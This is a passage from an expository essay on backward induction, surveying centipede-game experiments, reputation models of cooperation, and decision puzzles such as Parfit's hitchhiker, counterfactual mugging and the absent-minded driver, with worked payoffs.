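If Bob expected production and Ann chooses to barter, he might conclude that her good has size 2 or that she has made a mistake. Backwards rationalizability allows either conclusion, and he refuses to trade under both. Catonini and Penta prove more generally that, after any sequence of moves, the method gives the same predictions as it would for a new game starting at that point, with no restrictions on what players initially believe about each other's private information. In games of perfect information without ties, it gives the ordinary backward induction solution.

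Catonini and Penta argue that backward reasoning does not require players to treat unexpected moves as mistakes, although game theorists have often associated the two. A player who reasons backward can regard a surprising move as deliberate, as long as she thinks it does not restrict what the other player might sensibly do next. The view that every deviation is a mistake comes from a further assumption, common in equilibrium theories, that players never change their minds about each other's policies.

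Anyone who defends backward induction as a guide to play at every node must therefore accept that no past move would lead a rational player to expect irrational choices later. Those who follow Stalnaker and Binmore have to allow that players who begin with common knowledge of rationality could stop trusting each other's rationality after a single unexpected move, even in a game where their interests coincide. The two sides disagree about what a player would believe after something happened that she had thought impossible. The definition of rationality does not settle this, because it only requires her to choose well given her beliefs.

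## Does it pay to follow backward induction against real opponents?

Someone who plays a centipede game with a stranger can only guess how the stranger reasons, so she has to weigh what she might lose by passing against what she might gain. At node 1 of the four-node game, Ann does better by passing if she gives more than one chance in three that Bob will pass at node 2. The next two nodes offer the same gamble. The last column of the table assumes that a mover who gets another turn stops then:

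| Node | Mover | Mover stops | Mover passes, other stops | Mover passes, other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Bob | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 | 6 |

At each of the first three nodes, a player who passes loses one unit if the other player then stops, and gains two if the other player passes. Passing therefore has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the other player will pass is above one in three. At node 4, Bob loses one unit by passing, whatever he believes.

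Ann needs a stranger belief to justify passing at node 3 than at node 1. At node 3, she has to think Bob might pass at node 4 even though that would leave him worse off. At node 1, she can believe he is selfish and rational, as long as she also thinks he might expect her to pass at node 3.

### How a small doubt can sustain cooperation

Rosenthal's players were unsure what others would do at each node. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) considered players who are unsure what kind of opponent they face. Every move is then evidence about the player who makes it, so players can gain by protecting their reputations.

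Take the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each per round and mutual defection pays 1. Suppose Ann thinks Bob might play tit for tat, which means cooperating in round 1 and then copying whatever she did in the previous round. If he doesn't play tit for tat, assume for now that he always defects. Ann compares two plans:

| | Bob plays tit for tat | Bob always defects |
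|---|---|---|
| Ann always defects | 15 | 10 |
| Ann cooperates while Bob does, then defects in round 10 | 51 | 9 |

By cooperating, she risks 1 to gain 36. This is worth doing if the probability that Bob plays tit for tat is more than 1/37 (about 2.7%).

A selfish Bob who knows this has no reason to defect from the start. If he defects in round 1, Ann stops cooperating and he finishes with 15. If he imitates tit for tat for eight rounds and defects in the last two, he gets 47. Ann can foresee this and would like to defect just before he does, so cooperation begins to unravel from the end. But Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, two selfish players therefore cooperate in nearly every round.

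These players still reason backward from the last round, but they cooperate because their selfishness is not common knowledge. Not every doubt about the other player's selfishness leads to cooperation. If Ann thought that Bob might cooperate whatever she did, she would have no reason to cooperate herself.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. The model assumes the initial doubt without explaining it. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman tries to explain the doubt with an evolutionary model in which it arises from within the population.

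Evolution need not eliminate cooperation even when every Nash equilibrium involves constant defection. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and mutations occasionally introduce others. Some players, called Followers, defect in round 1 but cooperate afterwards if the other player cooperated. Among defectors, Followers do as well as anyone else, so they can become common by chance. Convincers, who cooperate for the first two rounds whatever happens, then have an advantage. For a wide range of payoffs, the population keeps cycling between different mixtures of strategies and never settles on defection.

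### What happened when people played for money

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Students played over networked computers and never faced the same opponent twice. Each game had two pots of money, which began at 40 cents and 10 cents. The player whose turn it was could take the larger pot and leave the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubled both.

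These payoffs make passing more attractive than it is for Ann. Compared with taking the money now, a player who passes gets half as much if the opponent then takes it, but can get four times as much if the opponent passes too. Passing therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the opponent passes is more than one in seven.

EconPort, an online resource for experimental economics, reports that 7% of the four-node games ended at the first node, compared with 1% of the six-node games and 15% of the four-node games with higher stakes. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, reports that only one of 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity, while nine never took it. One player earned $75 in under an hour, when taking the first pot in every game would have earned $7. Players learned to stop sooner as a session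 went on. When Cox and James repeated the study in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, got a very different result when highly ranked chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead, played a six-node game. Stopping at once gave the first player $4 and the second $1, while passing at every node gave them $256 and $64. The first player stopped immediately in 69% of the games, and every Grandmaster who moved first did so.

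In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) used the same payoffs with 206 players at two American chess tournaments. The players sat in separate rooms and did not know whom they were playing, though they probably assumed it was another chess player. Only 3.9% of the games ended at the first node, and none of the sixteen Grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

| Experiment | Players | Nodes | Payoffs from stopping at once (mover, other) | Games ended at first node |
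|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey | Students | 4 | $0.40, $0.10 | 7% |
| McKelvey and Palfrey, higher stakes | Students | 4 | $1.60, $0.40 | 15% |
| McKelvey and Palfrey, longer game | Students | 6 | $0.40, $0.10 | 1% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Chess players | 6 | $4, $1 | 69% |
| Levitt and colleagues | Chess players | 6 | $4, $1 | 3.9% |

The difference between the two chess experiments is hard to explain. Levitt and colleagues copied the earlier design closely, except that each pair also played two other games. The extra games can't explain much of the difference, because the players didn't know about them beforehand, and pairs who played the centipede game first stopped immediately even less often. The researchers suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, since before a game they sometimes agree on a draw or on how to split the prize money. But the players in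 the earlier study presumably knew these customs too.

Following backward induction would have been expensive in the second experiment, where first movers who passed at node 1 earned $44.85 on average, against $4 for stopping. Even the 69% in the first experiment does not show that stopping was profitable there. With these payoffs, a first mover should stop only if fewer than one opponent in seven would pass.

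The second experiment is more typical of the wider literature. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) reviewed centipede experiments from 1992 to 2016 and found that people cooperated often, except under certain extreme conditions. The payoffs were among the strongest influences on cooperation.

### Limited foresight

People might pass because they cannot follow the backward induction argument. To test this, Levitt and colleagues had the same chess players compete for $10 in the race to 100, the number game that a player can win by working backward from 100. One player's gain is the other's loss, so nobody has a reason to play badly out of kindness. A player who knows the winning sequence can also follow it however well the opponent reasons.

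Even experts at looking ahead did badly when the pattern of winning totals was less obvious. When players could raise the total by any number from 1 to 9, the winning totals were 10, 20, 30 and so on, and 57% of pairs were on the winning path from the earliest possible point. When they could raise it by up to 10, the winning totals started 1, 12, 23, and only 13% of pairs were.

But skill in these games did not predict stopping in the centipede. Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either race, ten moved first in the centipede, and none of those ten stopped at the first node. The fifteen stopped at 17% of their opportunities. The players who failed to solve either race before the final step stopped about as rarely.

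Limited foresight matters more in other games. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) studied over forty years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants take turns spinning a wheel and deciding whether to spin again. The contestants made systematic errors. Only one can win, so kindness is again an unlikely explanation. Many seemed to think only about beating the next person to spin.

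People can also understand the argument and still not act on it. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote Selten's impression that mathematically trained people accept the logic of backward induction but refuse to be guided by it in practice. They propose that players with a coarse sense of value cannot rank some payoffs and, out of inertia, keep passing until they have a clear reason to stop.

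### Concern for the other player

The last node is the simplest test of generosity because nobody moves afterwards. In the chess players' game, the player at node 6 could stop and take $128, leaving $32 for the opponent, or pass and take $64, leaving $256. Levitt and colleagues found that 37% of those who reached node 6 passed, including both of the perfect racers who got there. These players may have been generous, or may have wanted to repay an opponent who had already passed three times. Poor foresight and mistaken beliefs about the opponent are unlikely explanations.

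McKelvey and Palfrey showed that if players think there is a small chance of meeting an altruist, selfish players will sometimes pass early on, as in the reputation model. But in a follow-up experiment, also described in Engineering & Science, players passed even when altruism could not explain it. The pots started out equal, and each pass moved money from one to the other without increasing the total, so both generous and selfish players should have stopped at once. Yet more than half the games went past the first node. The researchers then turned to a model in which everyone makes mistakes, makes costly ones less often, and knows that others do the same. This model is close to Rosenthal's original proposal and fitted both experiments.

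Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede*, varied what players received if both always passed. In one group of 164 people, they got nothing, and in another group of 162, they split the money equally. A first player who follows backward induction stops at once in both versions. However, games with the equal split were about 24 percentage points more likely to reach the end. In that group, 30% of games ended at the first step the first time people played, and 15% the second time.

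People who departed from backward induction were also more generous in a separate task about dividing money, while players' scores on a test of whether they think past a tempting wrong answer did not predict how they played. This favours concern for others over poor reasoning as the explanation. But to fit the results, Saponara and colleagues used a model in which players gave the other person's money a weight of 0.1 when the game ended with nothing and 0.4 when it ended with an equal split, and a stable concern for others should not depend on how the game ends. The higher weight may partly reflect players' expectation that the other person would also aim for the equal split.

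### Doubt about the other's reasoning

If beliefs about the opponent matter, people should play differently when told whom they are facing. The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports that students ended the game immediately ten times as often against chess players as against other students. The students were no better at reasoning backward when they faced chess players, but they had reason to expect chess players to pass less often.

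In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) measured such beliefs directly. Wang had 120 students play fifteen rounds of a three-node game, changing partners between rounds. As in Ann's case, the first mover did better by passing if the chance that the second mover would pass back was above one in three. Half the students played a version in which the total money never grew. Wang also paid the students for accurate predictions about each other.

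Players usually chose what was best given their stated beliefs. The proportion was not significantly below 80%, and it was higher when the total was fixed. Wang's explanation is that some people like to increase the total and others expect them to, so concern for others also affects what selfish players believe.

The measure may make first movers look less rational than they were. Wang asked them only whether the second mover was more likely to pass or to stop. Someone who put the chance of a pass at 40% would be right to answer "stop" and to pass herself, but Wang's method would count her choice as irrational.

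The second movers' beliefs bear on the dispute about what Bob should think after Ann passes. Common strong belief in rationality requires him to be certain that she passed because she expected him to pass, and that she plans to stop at node 3. Very few second movers held this belief after a pass. Certainty is a demanding standard that excludes someone who is 95% sure, but theories of this kind require it.

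People may also assume that others think less carefully than they do. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a model in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and everyone else believes that all other players are less sophisticated than they are. The model makes the unusual prediction that players will stop later when they have to say in advance where they would stop than when they choose node by node.

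In the four-node game, if Bob picks at random at node 2, he passes half the time. If he instead picks at random from three plans (stop at node 2, stop at node 4, or never stop), he passes at node 2 two thirds of the time. Ann therefore has more reason to pass if she thinks he might choose this way. Standard game theory treats choosing at each node and choosing a plan in advance as equivalent, but players stopped later when they chose a plan in advance in all six games that Hu and colleagues used. The model fitted best when it also allowed for mistakes that become rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff.

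### Is passing irrational?

A player who passes may be rational and may have reasoned backward. Experimenters control the money, but backward induction uses payoffs that include everything a player cares about. By backward induction, someone who would give up $64 so that a stranger gets $224 more should pass at the last node. If the other player knows this, they should pass at the node before.

These results also don't refute Aumann's theorem, which applies only if the players' rationality is common knowledge. When selfish players pass, it isn't. Wang objects that both chess studies assumed common knowledge of rationality among chess players, although no experiment can verify it. The Grandmasters who stopped at once might have known that their opponents were rational, or might only have expected them to take the money.

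To judge whether a pass was rational, a researcher needs to know what the player wanted and believed. The experiments can show more directly whether stopping at once is a good way to make money, and for the first movers in *Checkmate* it would have been a very bad one. They cannot show what players should do if each is certain that the other is rational, or knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way.

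## When does the best plan require a later choice that looks worse?

The best plan and the best later choice normally agree. If the woman who looks for work over three years gets a bad offer in year 1, she does best to turn it down, and the best policy she could have picked beforehand also has her turn it down. In some other problems, an agent can work out the best policy in advance and then reach a node where another choice has a higher expected payoff than the one the policy requires. This can happen even though her tastes have not changed and she planned for everything that has happened.

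### Why plan and choice normally agree

They must agree if four conditions hold:

1. One agent makes all the choices, and she wants the same things throughout.
2. She never forgets what she has observed or done.
3. She maximises expected utility, and her later probabilities are her earlier ones conditional on what she has since observed.
4. The chances and payoffs in each branch do not depend on what she would do in other branches.

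Take any node that she might reach under some policy. Let r be the probability that she reaches it, and C the expected payoff from there on. Let A be the contribution of all the paths that miss this node, which is the sum of their payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Then

value of the policy = A + r × C

Suppose she changes only what she does from this node on. She can do this because her memory lets her tell the node apart from those she has already passed. By the fourth condition, the change affects neither A nor r, so if it raises C, it raises the value of the whole policy by r times the increase in C. A policy that is best ex ante must therefore also be best from every node she might reach by following it.

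Conversely, if she does as well as possible from each of the first nodes at which she might have to choose, she does as well as possible overall. This is because a policy's value is the average of its values at those nodes, weighted by the chances of reaching them, which she cannot influence.

In the job search, waiting after a bad first offer gains her 2 in a branch she has a 50% chance of reaching, so it adds 1 to the plan's expected value.

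In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call a policy time consistent if the agent never reaches a point at which a different policy for the rest of the problem would have a higher expected payoff. They describe it as well known that, when the agent has perfect recall, a policy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. This result does not cover nodes that she never reaches under the policy, where planning to do something foolish does not lower her ex ante expected payoff. Backward induction is stricter because it requires the best choice at those nodes too.

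The fourth condition obviously holds in most decisions, so people rarely mention it. It fails when someone predicts what the agent would do and acts on the prediction.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) adapt a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert. A motorist offers to drive her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He has no way to make her pay, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. For her, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

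```
Motorist's forecast
├─ she would refuse → he leaves her: −1,000,000
└─ she would pay → they reach the city, and she chooses
                    ├─ pay:    −1,000
                    └─ refuse:  0
```

Suppose he is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would not. The two policies then have these values ex ante:

- paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- refusing: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

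Paying is better by almost a million. It would still be the better policy if the motorist were right only 50.03% of the time.

Once she is in the city, she can either pay the $1,000 or keep it. An agent who follows CDT refuses to pay, because paying cannot affect a ride that is already over. An agent who follows EDT also refuses, because she already knows that the motorist rescued her, so paying would give her no further evidence of that and would leave her $1,000 poorer. If either agent can foresee this in the desert, she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the motorist will probably drive off.

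The fourth condition fails because her chance of dying in the desert depends on what she would do in the city. If she switches from paying to refusing, C rises from −1,000 to 0, but r falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Backward induction also has trouble here because it replaces a chance node with an average weighted by stated probabilities, and nobody can write those probabilities on the tree without first knowing her policy.

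*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the motorist has ordinary reasons for what he does, unlike the predictors in most such problems. He wants his money, so one can also treat the story as a two-player game. The hitchhiker's promise to pay is then like Bob's promise to pass in the centipede game, which Ann has no reason to believe. By backward induction, the hitchhiker refuses to pay at the last node. The motorist foresees this and leaves her behind, although both would have preferred a paid ride. His skill at detecting lies would save her only if she really were going to pay, and she won't if she chooses afresh in the city.

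### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent cannot see whether the predictor has put a million dollars in the second box. Gary Drescher proposed a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

```
Predictor's forecast of the choice at two full boxes
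├─ both boxes → second box empty; agent takes the first: 1,000
└─ one box → second box full, and the agent chooses
              ├─ take only the second box: 1,000,000
              └─ take both boxes:          1,001,000
```

The forecast concerns what the agent would do at the node with two full boxes, even if she never gets there. An agent who would take both will usually see an empty box, and what she would have done at the other node is the reason it is empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the policies are worth:

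- one box when both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- both boxes when both are full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Once an agent reaches the node, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. CDT agents take both, as they do in standard Newcomb. EDT agents also take both, although they take only one when they can't see inside.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the change in EDT with diagrams of how the facts in the problem depend on each other. In standard Newcomb, an agent's act is evidence about her decision rule, which is evidence about the prediction, which is evidence about the money. When she can see the money, she already knows the prediction, so her act gives her no further evidence about it. An agent who follows CDT never uses this chain, because she asks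 what would happen if she set her act independently of its usual causes.

An agent who follows EDT takes one box and expects $990,000 when the second box is covered, but she expects only $11,000 when it is uncovered. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that she would pay for a blindfold. When the four conditions hold, free information can never lower the value of the best plan, because the agent could always ignore what she learned. Here information can lower her expected payoff, because the predictor responds to what she would do with it.

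Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, and the payoffs support this. Adding 1,001,000 to every payoff in the hitchhiker's tree gives exactly the tree for the transparent boxes, and adding a constant does not change any comparison between policies or acts. Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with two full boxes should take both.

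Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may picture death in the desert more vividly than an empty box, or may feel that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved their life. The moral explanation would remove the problem instead of solving it, because payoffs include everything the agent cares about. If she would give up more than $1,000 to avoid cheating the motorist, refusing to pay is worse for her even after she reaches the city, so her plan and her later choice agree. The case is a test only for an agent without such a strong aversion to cheating.

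### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has at least survived, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent who pays gets nothing for her money. Omega, a completely honest being who can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. After the coin lands tails, Omega tells her the rules and the result.

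```
Fair coin
├─ heads → Omega checks what she would do on tails
│           ├─ she would pay:    10,000
│           └─ she would refuse: 0
└─ tails → Omega asks for $100, and she chooses
            ├─ pay:    −100
            └─ refuse:  0
```

Before the coin is tossed, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that an agent following either CDT or EDT refuses. Paying has no effect on the heads branch, and since the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying cannot be evidence that she will receive $10,000.

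Nesov rules out the obvious reasons for paying anyway. The agent will never meet Omega again, so she cannot be building a reputation. She did not know about the game before the toss, so she could not have bound herself to pay, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. She never adopted a policy of paying, and 4,950 is the value she would have put on that policy if someone had asked.

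The fourth condition fails in a different way here. The hitchhiker's choice in the city affects how likely she is to get there. Omega asks for money with probability ½ whatever the agent's policy is, so r stays the same, but her choice on tails changes A because it determines her payoff on heads.

This affects who benefits. Suppose that in each case half the people would pay and half would refuse. Of the hitchhikers who reach the city, 99% are payers, and almost all of them would have died if they had been refusers. Of the people who see tails, half are payers, and each is $100 worse off than the refusers who see tails. Only payers who see heads gain. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because people like her survive does not yet have a reason to pay Omega.

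The ex ante value also depends on how early it is calculated. Nesov gets 4,950 by assuming that the agent will meet Omega. In the discussion under his post, a reader imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that, before either appears, the agent thinks she will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so refusing is the better policy once p is above about 0.33. "Before anything has been observed" has to mean before the agent has heard of Omega, and the case for paying then depends on which such beings she initially thinks she is likely to meet.

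### The absent-minded driver

A plan and a later choice can also seem to conflict when nobody predicts anything. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first leads to a dangerous area, and if he misses both he will have to spend the night in a motel. The exits look alike to him, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

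```
First intersection
├─ exit: 0 (dangerous area)
└─ continue → second intersection, which looks the same
               ├─ exit: 4 (home)
               └─ continue: 1 (motel)
```

Game theorists put nodes that an agent cannot tell apart in the same information set. A policy has to treat these nodes alike, so the driver cannot plan to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. He gets 1 if he plans to continue and 0 if he plans to exit, so continuing is the better plan.

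When he arrives at an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because he planned to continue at both. Exiting is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But if he exits at intersections, this must be the first one, where exiting is worth 0. That gives him a reason to continue, and if he plans to continue, the two intersections are equally likely again.

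He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. Randomising would never help an agent who satisfied the four conditions, but it helps the driver because it gives him some chance of doing different things at two places he can't tell apart.

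The second condition does not hold here, so the argument for agreement fails. If he changes what he does at the second intersection, he also changes what he does at the first, which changes the chance r of reaching the second.

### Choosing again at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein then let the driver reconsider at an intersection. If he made the trip many times with p = 2/3, he would reach the second intersection on two trips out of three, so three arrivals in every five would be at the first. He therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now asks which p would be best from here on, both at this intersection and at any later one. If he is at the first, p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. On average, this comes to

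3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The best p is now 1/3, which is worth 9/5, while his original 2/3 is worth 8/5. He has learned only that he has reached an intersection, which he knew would happen, yet he wants to halve his probability of continuing.

Changing p also changes how likely he is to be at the second intersection, so he would have to revise his beliefs and recalculate. Recalculating leaves p unchanged only when p is 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein find that this is the only time-consistent policy, and it is worth about 1.19 ex ante, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

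The calculation is odd because the driver varies p while holding fixed the 2/5 chance that he is at the second intersection, and that chance is 2/5 only because he continues at the first with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this as one possible resolution of the problem. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection does.

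Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. The driver, they argue, can decide only what to do at the intersection where he is. He has to take his behaviour at the other one as given, while recognising that he will reason there exactly as he does here. Suppose, then, that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection:

- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
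- If he continues now, he gets 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 on average at the first and 1 at the second: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. He is indifferent only when p is 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same fix in their own paper and proved that an optimal policy always passes this test.

The agreement is weaker than in the job search, though. The driver has no reason to abandon his plan, but no positive reason to follow it either, since exiting for certain would look just as good. And if he cannot randomise, the repair fails. Given that he continues at the other intersection, exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he still wants to depart from the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) insist in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, that the puzzle is strongest in this case.

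### Trips and arrivals

One discrepancy remains, because the driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an intersection, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with pointing this out. The driver would consider 4/3 a fair price in the bar for giving up the trip, but would turn it down at the first intersection.

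The difference comes from averaging over arrivals instead of trips. In nine trips, he exits at the first intersection three times on average and gets nothing. On the other six trips he reaches the second intersection, where he exits twice for 4 each and continues four times for 1 each. The total is 12, or 4/3 per trip. But the nine trips include fifteen arrivals, and each of the six trips with a nonzero payoff includes two of them. Averaging over arrivals therefore counts those payoffs twice, which gives 24/15, or 8/5.

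Both averages are correct answers to different questions. Counting arrivals is right when a bet is offered at every arrival. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry consider a traveller whose car continues at each intersection with probability ½. A $30 ticket pays $100 if she ends up beyond the second intersection, which happens one time in four. If she buys one ticket at the start, she loses $5 on average. If she buys one at every intersection she reaches, she gains $5 on average, because she can win only on trips where she buys two.

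Whether the driver should count trips or arrivals when he decides depends on what he takes himself to be deciding. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe two combinations under which the best plan always passes the test at the later node. An agent can follow CDT, treat his present act as affecting only the present node, and count arrivals. This is the repair by Aumann and colleagues. Or he can follow EDT, treat his present choice as showing what he does at every node that looks like this one, and count trips. The table gives the probability of continuing at which each type of driver would be content:

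| | Counts arrivals | Counts trips |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: the choice affects this intersection only | 2/3 | 0.74 |
| EDT: the choice shows what he does at both | 0.53 | 2/3 |

The other two combinations err in opposite directions. An EDT driver who counts arrivals gives double weight to the trips that reach the second intersection, once in his beliefs and once in his choice, so he is too inclined to exit there. A CDT driver who counts trips gives those trips too little weight. An EDT driver who counts trips also chooses correctly when he cannot randomise. He compares exiting everywhere, worth 0, with continuing everywhere, worth 1, and continues as planned.

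### Can the driver decide for his later self?

Aumann and colleagues argue that the driver cannot decide at one intersection what he will do at the next, because that would take a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it would be just as mysterious if the driver could change his mind now and be sure that this was no evidence of what he would do a few minutes later in identical circumstances.

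They also offer a version in which the driver does have control. A program computes his policy at each intersection, and he can accept the result or replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that continues with some other fixed probability. If he is sure that he would have accepted the 2/3 policy at any earlier intersection, switching now to a program that continues with probability 1/3 is worth 9/5, while accepting is worth 8/5. So he departs from the plan, and in this version he is right about what he controls.

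But the power to replace the program also changes which plan is best. Suppose that at each intersection he replaces it with probability ½ and otherwise continues. He gets 1 on average if he replaces it at the first intersection, 3 if he does so at the second, and 1 if he never does. His expected payoff ex ante is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 1.5, which is more than 4/3. So once he has the option, never using it is not the best plan. His wish to use it at the intersection reflects a real gain that he could have foreseen in the bar.

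The driver's puzzle therefore seems to be more about which choices he has than about a conflict between planning and choosing. Once a description of the case specifies those choices, and he matches his beliefs to it, the best plan remains best when he reconsiders it. Piccione and Rubinstein would not go that far, because they think that several descriptions are reasonable and that the theory gives no grounds for picking one. They do say that keeping to the best plan made in advance is "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

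The other half of the agreement result does fail when the agent forgets. Suppose a woman puts her passport in the left or the right drawer, forgets which, and later has time to open only one. She gets 2 if she uses the right drawer both times, 1 if she uses the left both times, and 0 if she opens the wrong drawer. If her policy is to use the left drawer, she cannot gain by changing either choice alone, since she would then miss the passport. Each choice is best given the other, but using the right drawer both times would be better. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure. An agent with perfect recall can find the best plan by starting from the last choice and working backward, improving one choice at a time. For agents who forget, Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

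### When the predictor runs a copy

The agent whom Omega asks for money may be in a similar position to the forgetful driver. Tewolde and colleagues note that an agent can face the same decision in reality and in a simulation that someone else runs to predict her, and that the real agent lacks the simulated one's information. One can treat this as imperfect recall.

Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega finds out what the agent would do on tails by running an exact simulation of her, in which she sees tails and hears the request for $100. An agent who has just heard the request cannot tell whether she is the real one, after tails, or the simulated one, after heads. The two are equally likely. If she is real, paying costs $100. If she is a simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. An agent who follows CDT and cares about what the real agent receives therefore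 values paying at ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950, the same as its value before the coin toss. She pays, so her choice no longer conflicts with her plan.

This works only if making the prediction involves something that has the agent's experiences and cares about the real agent's money. The motorist in the desert predicts by reading the hitchhiker's face, and other predictors might use a questionnaire or the behavior of similar people. Once in the city, the hitchhiker can be sure that she isn't part of the motorist's prediction, so she has no reason to pay under CDT.

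### Separability

Backward induction relies on separability, the principle that the right choice at a node depends only on what can still happen from that node on. The analyst uses this principle twice, first when she settles a node by looking only at the payoffs beyond it, and again when she removes the node and treats its value as fixed. In the formula for the value of a policy, separability means maximising C and ignoring A and r.

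An agent who satisfies the four conditions loses nothing by this, because her choice at the node cannot change A or r. The hitchhiker's choice changes r, and so does the choice of the agent who sees two full boxes. The choice of the person who meets Omega changes A. In all three cases, the act with the highest C belongs to the policy with the lower value. The dispute is about whether an agent who already knows which branch she is on should give any weight to the other branches, not about the arithmetic.

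CDT and EDT both recommend departing from the best plan in these cases. Agents who follow either theory update on what they have observed, then compare their options from their current position. CDT compares what each act would cause, and EDT compares what each act would be evidence of. Both theories therefore respect separability. They disagree in the standard Newcomb problem because the contents of the opaque box are still hidden, and the agent's choice can be evidence about them. Nothing relevant is hidden once the hitchhiker has reached the city, the agent has seen two full boxes, or the coin has landed tails, so the two theories agree.

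The driver's case is different because someone who believes in separability can accept the repair by Aumann and colleagues. On that account, the driver judges each act by what may still follow from it, given where he thinks he is, and he sees no reason to change his plan. His case shows that an apparent conflict can come from a mistaken view of what one controls or where one might be. Such a mistake can explain the other three conflicts only when the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

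Piccione and Rubinstein describe two principles that conflict in the driver's case. One is to maximise expected payoff at each moment, given one's beliefs. The other is that someone who has chosen an optimal policy need not check it again unless her information or tastes change. The second principle supports the driver who sticks to his plan, because he always knew that he would reach an intersection. It does not support paying in the other two cases, because the hitchhiker has learned that she is in the city and the person who meets Omega has learned that the coin landed tails. To defend paying in these cases, one needs the stronger principle that new information is no reason to choose again if the policy already allowed for it.

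## Can it be rational to keep to a plan one would no longer choose?

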